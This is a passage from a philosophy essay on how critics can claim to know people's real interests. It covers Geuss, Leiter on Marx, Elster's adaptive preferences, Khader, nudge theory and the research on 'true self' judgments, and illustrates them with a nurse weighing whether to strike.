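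Geuss set out two tests for real interests. On the perfect-knowledge test, they are the interests a person would form if she knew all the facts about her situation and about what would satisfy her. On the optimal-conditions test, they are the interests she would form if she were free, that is, correctly informed and not deprived or coerced. Gilabert suggests that the two might converge, since people may be able to gain perfect knowledge only when they are free. But they can differ in an ordinary case. Mara might vote against the strike even if she knew everything about the hospital's finances, because she has no money to fall back on, but she might vote for it if she had six months' rent in the bank and no reason to fear her manager.

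One objection to the perfect-knowledge test is that some people might know everything and still want something monstrous. Geuss replied that this objection takes too moralistic a view of social criticism. He has a point, because a tyrant's real interests could be appalling. But his reply is little help to a critic who hoped that knowledge would make everyone's interests compatible.

The optimal-conditions test looks utopian, because what people would want if free of poverty and fear may have little to do with what would help them now. It also runs into the conditional fallacy again, since imagining Mara without any deprivation removes the low pay that gave her an interest in striking. We could repair the test as Railton repaired his, by asking what a free and secure Mara would want for the actual Mara, who is neither. Gilabert mentions a more modest use of the test. People are seldom so deprived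 or ignorant that they can't glimpse anything better, and a critic can recommend a step in that direction without describing perfect freedom.

As a safeguard, Geuss added that the people a theory addresses must be "the final judges" of whether they are being coerced. A critic who accepts this predicts that the nurses will agree with him once they are informed and unafraid, and he may be wrong. The theory of imputed consciousness avoids this risk. Even if the nurses do agree, their agreement is weak evidence if he has spent months persuading them, just as Fichte's uneducated citizens might approve of their education only because they had received it.

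### Mistakes about means

Many of Marx's own claims need less defence than this. In *How Are Ideologies False?*, Leiter (2024) distinguishes a person's intrinsic interests, which are things good in themselves for her or essential to her survival, from her extrinsic interests, which are the means to them. He argues that when Marx said people were wrong about their interests, he usually meant they were wrong about the means.

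In the French Revolution, peasants and urban workers did most of the fighting. They were right that they were badly off under the monarchy, but in Marx's view they were wrong to think that property rights and political freedoms would emancipate them, because these mainly helped people who already had money and education. Marx also attacked the English economist Thomas Malthus for defending poverty as unavoidable. Malthus argued that relief for the poor would increase their numbers and so undo any good it did. Poor people who believed him would still have known they were miserable and wanted enough to eat, but would have given up hope of a society in which everyone had it.

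A critic who corrects a mistake like this is doing what Mara's friend did when she told Mara the rent. He appeals to something people already want, and they can check what he tells them. This is the most defensible way to claim that a whole population is wrong about its interests. But no document like the landlord's letter can settle whether public ownership would feed people better than private ownership, which is a difficult question about causes. Leiter observes that ideologies can exploit this complexity, but critics of ideology face it too.

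People can disagree about whom an ideology serves. Leiter describes how the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson accuses liberal elites of passing off their own interests as everyone's. Marxists make the same accusation against the owners of capital. Nobody can choose between the two accusations without first deciding what is in most people's interest.

Most workers may also have made no mistake. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Lukes discusses, argued that a few individuals can be deluded but that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale". On his account, workers consent to capitalism when they act as if they could improve their material conditions within it, and they withdraw their consent if it stops delivering enough. He probably overstates the point, since some mass delusions have lasted. Still, anyone who thinks workers are mistaken about capitalism should first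 check what those workers have been getting from it.

Leiter does find in Marx one intrinsic interest that people may fail to recognise. Marx thought human beings need to make things for reasons other than survival, as the people who painted the caves at Lascaux did. Someone exhausted by forty years of wage work might not know she has this need. Leiter is sympathetic to the idea but does not try to prove it. He notes that it depends either on an objectivist view or on the assumption that people would recognise the need under better conditions.

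### Objectivism without commands

Gilabert prefers the objectivist view. He thinks workers have real interests in controlling what they do, developing their talents and cooperating with others, and that many jobs frustrate all three. Some familiar stories help to reconcile people to such jobs, such as that anyone who works hard will be well off, or that a person's worth depends on beating competitors. Not everyone can succeed by that second standard, because every competition has losers.

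Gilabert's main argument for objectivism concerns how people explain a change in what they want. A warehouse packer who has always thought that work is only for the wages might join a cooperative, come to value having a say in how it is run, and conclude that having a say would have been good for her all along. Gilabert thinks that subjectivists cannot make good sense of her conclusion, because on their view having a say was not good for her until she wanted it. He adds that subjectivism can make people complacent, since they could answer every criticism with "I am doing what I want".

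These arguments work against a subjectivist who counts only the packer's present wants, but a full-information theorist can agree that having a say was good for her before she joined.

Social critics face a dilemma. If they appeal only to values that people already hold, they may be unable to criticise what a bad society has taught those people to value. If they bring in other values, they risk treating people like children. Gilabert responds by asking separately whether a critic's claim is true, whether the critic is justified in believing it, whether he expresses it in a way that respects the people he is addressing, and whether it will move them to act. A critic could be right about someone's interests and still not be entitled to lecture her about them.

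He also gives self-determination a large place in his own theory. People have a moral right to decide how others promote their good, they often know better than anyone else what benefits them, and having a say is itself part of a good life. He concludes that a society should offer people real chances of better work but not force anyone to take them. He says philosophers should offer their views about well-being as hypotheses for everyone to discuss.

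This is a good answer to the charge that objectivism leads to authoritarianism. Like Berlin's argument about coercion, it lets us say that something is good for a person without pretending that she has agreed to it. It offers less reassurance about how officials will use a list of other people's interests, which depends more on courts and elections than on a theory of well-being. An official who claimed to be carrying out people's own idealised preferences would need to be watched as closely as one who relied on such a list.

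### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to question whether satisfying people's wants is a good measure of how well a society treats them. If we go by the fox's wants, he loses nothing by going without grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so it would be odd to cite his opinion as a reason for not giving him any.

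Elster used the term "adaptive preference formation" for cases where a person, without noticing, stops wanting what she can't have. He distinguished this from learning and from what a Stoic does when she deliberately trains herself not to want such things. Someone who has tried living in both the city and the country and prefers the city will usually still prefer it when she is free to choose again, whereas an adapted preference tends to reverse when the missing option comes back.

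Whether information alone would undo the adaptation depends on what has changed in the fox. In the fable, he has come to believe falsely that the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct him. A different fox might know that the grapes are sweet but have lost his taste for sweet things after years of jumping. Tasting a grape might or might not revive it. A third might still like grapes but have built a satisfying life around hunting mice, and it isn't obvious that he has anything to correct.

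Real cases often combine these. The economist Amartya Sen reported a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Almost none of the widows did, although they were among the most deprived people in the region. If a doctor had told a widow that she was anaemic, she might have believed him and still thought that the family should not spend money on her.

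Telling a person how she came to want something may make her suspicious of the want, but it does not show that the want is bad. Mara's love of independence may have begun with a bullying ward sister, and independence might still be good for her. Elster's comparison between learning and adaptation suggests a better test, which is to give a person the option she lacked and see what she does. This changes her situation as well as her information, so it resembles Geuss's optimal conditions more than his perfect knowledge. We can use a full-information account to predict the result only if it lets the informed person imagine being free, and someone who has never been free may not imagine it well.

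Calling a woman's wants adapted can also insult her by suggesting that she has no mind of her own, and it gives aid workers and officials an excuse to stop listening to her. The philosopher Uma Narayan described women in a Muslim community in Old Delhi who wore the veil. Some disliked the discomfort and the restrictions, but the veil also brought them standing and security. They understood this trade-off, and Narayan described them as bargaining with patriarchy.

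In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the American philosopher Serene Khader tries to keep the idea of adaptive preferences without insulting the people who have them. She defines a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is at odds with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we have reason to think she would change it under better conditions. The definition does not imply that she is irrational or lacks autonomy. A woman who eats last and least when food is short may think that she deserves less than her husband. She may instead be feeding her sons because she will depend on them when she is old. In that case her choice is sensible given her terrible options, and a pension would help her more than encouragement to respect herself.

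An outsider can't tell which is true by watching her eat. Khader therefore treats the suspicion that a preference is adapted as a reason to talk to the woman about what she wants and what stands in her way. This answers much of the charge of disrespect, but not all of it, because the outsider still begins from a view of what basic flourishing requires, which the woman may not share. But Khader deliberately keeps that view minimal, and the claim that better conditions would change the woman's preference is a prediction that could prove false.

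### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein hoped to do without any theory of flourishing, since their nudges are meant to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Grill points out in *Respect for what?* that they sometimes seem to mean the preferences people actually have and sometimes the ones they would have with complete information and self-control. It also matters when people judge. If the hospital enrols Mara in savings plan A, she may say a year later that it suits her, but she might have said the same about plan B.

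Robert Sugden, one of the economists who criticised preference purification, emphasises this difficulty. Mara may have no judgment of her own for the hospital to follow until it has chosen a default. Sunstein replied in 2018 that people often have a clear aim beforehand, as a driver does when she consults a satnav. He accepted that the standard is harder to apply when the nudge creates the preference.

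Sugden thinks that public policy should respect people's choices whether or not they reflect coherent preferences. He finds it more natural for people to identify with "the acting self", the one who buys and sells, than with a self that makes plans and reflects on them. Grill objects that a person who identifies with her acting self has already reflected on who she is, and it is hard to see why her reflective self would endorse all her choices, including the ones she knows to be slips.

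His own proposal is to respect both choices and preferences. Choices count for something even when they are mistaken. If a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake, a colleague has good reason to stop him, but taking the wrap off his tray without a word would still be a little disrespectful. A person's preferences also count when she isn't the one choosing. If we have to lend a friend a jacket for a hike, and we know she always prefers a fashionable one to a windproof one, we have some reason to lend her the fashionable one although she will be cold.

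Grill gives extra weight to what he calls true preferences. He starts from the preferences a person already has, rather than those a cleverer person would have, and removes some until the rest could all be satisfied together in the actual world. When two conflict, he removes the weaker one. In his example, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge because he believes it is the only way to save his family, but he could not save them even if he got across. Suppose his preference for saving them has a strength of 90 and his preference for staying alive a strength of 60. If we count all his actual preferences, we should let him cross. But crossing could not satisfy his wish to save his family, so that wish is not a true preference, and his wish to stay alive counts in favour of stopping him.

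The filter's great advantage is that it never adds a want the person does not have, so it avoids most of the trouble with SuperReasoner, the inner rational agent whom economists imagined inside Joe. For the same reason, it can do little about adaptation. If the fox has really stopped wanting grapes, no filter will restore the desire, and his remaining preferences may fit together very well.

The filter also depends on the observer's beliefs about what is possible. Grill considers an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion. Many Witnesses refuse transfusions partly because they hope to live forever in a paradise on earth. Grill thinks this hope cannot be fulfilled, so he does not count it as a true preference, and he concludes that there is some reason to give the blood even against the patient's choice. He adds that the choice and the actual preference also deserve respect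 and may well outweigh this reason. But a doctor who shared the patient's faith would apply the same filter and get a different answer.

### Whose values are deep down?

People's views about religion and morality may affect what they think someone else wants. The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested this in three studies, published in 2014 as *Value Judgments and the True Self*. In the first, participants read about people whose behaviour had changed, and judged how far the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. They were more likely to see the true self in a change they thought morally good than in one they thought bad. The second study included changes that American liberals and conservatives evaluate differently, and each side tended to see the true self in the behaviour it approved of.

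The third study tested a rival explanation, that people think feelings reveal the true self better than beliefs do, or the reverse. Participants read about a man called Mark whose feelings and beliefs conflict. In one version, he believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In the other, he believes that it is acceptable but has negative feelings about it. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see Mark's true self in his attraction to men in the first version, and in his tolerant belief in the second. Kant would have identified Mark's proper self with his reason in both versions, whereas the participants chose between feeling and belief according to their own values.

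Julian De Freitas and colleagues later looked for the tendency to see the true self as good in people who might not share it. In 2018 they reported finding it even among Americans with a low opinion of human nature, and also in Russia, Singapore and Colombia. These results support the finding about good and bad changes more directly than the finding about politics, since people who agree that everyone is good deep down may also agree about what goodness is.

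The experiments give us a reason to distrust anyone who reports what another person wants deep down, particularly when the report matches the speaker's own values. An organiser who believes in solidarity may see it beneath Mara's fear, and a manager who believes that nurses should never leave their patients may see devotion beneath her resentment about pay. Either could check his judgment by reversing the case. The organiser, for example, could ask whether he would call Mara's guilt her true self if she were eager to strike but felt guilty about it.

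The participants were judging short descriptions of strangers whom they could not question. They were also judging who someone really was, not what would be good for him. An objectivist can admit that his values affect his view of a person's good, since he thinks judging what is good requires values. He goes wrong only if he presents that judgment as a discovery about what the person wants. A claim may also be true even if the speaker's politics led him to it. The organiser's politics do not change the figures in the hospital's accounts, though they might explain why he read the accounts so carefully.

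He could also make it easier for Mara to answer for herself. If the union set up a fund to pay strikers' rent, she would no longer have to worry about her landlord when she voted, and he would learn whether he had been right about her fear. She might still vote no, perhaps because of her patients or because she thinks the union has misread the accounts.
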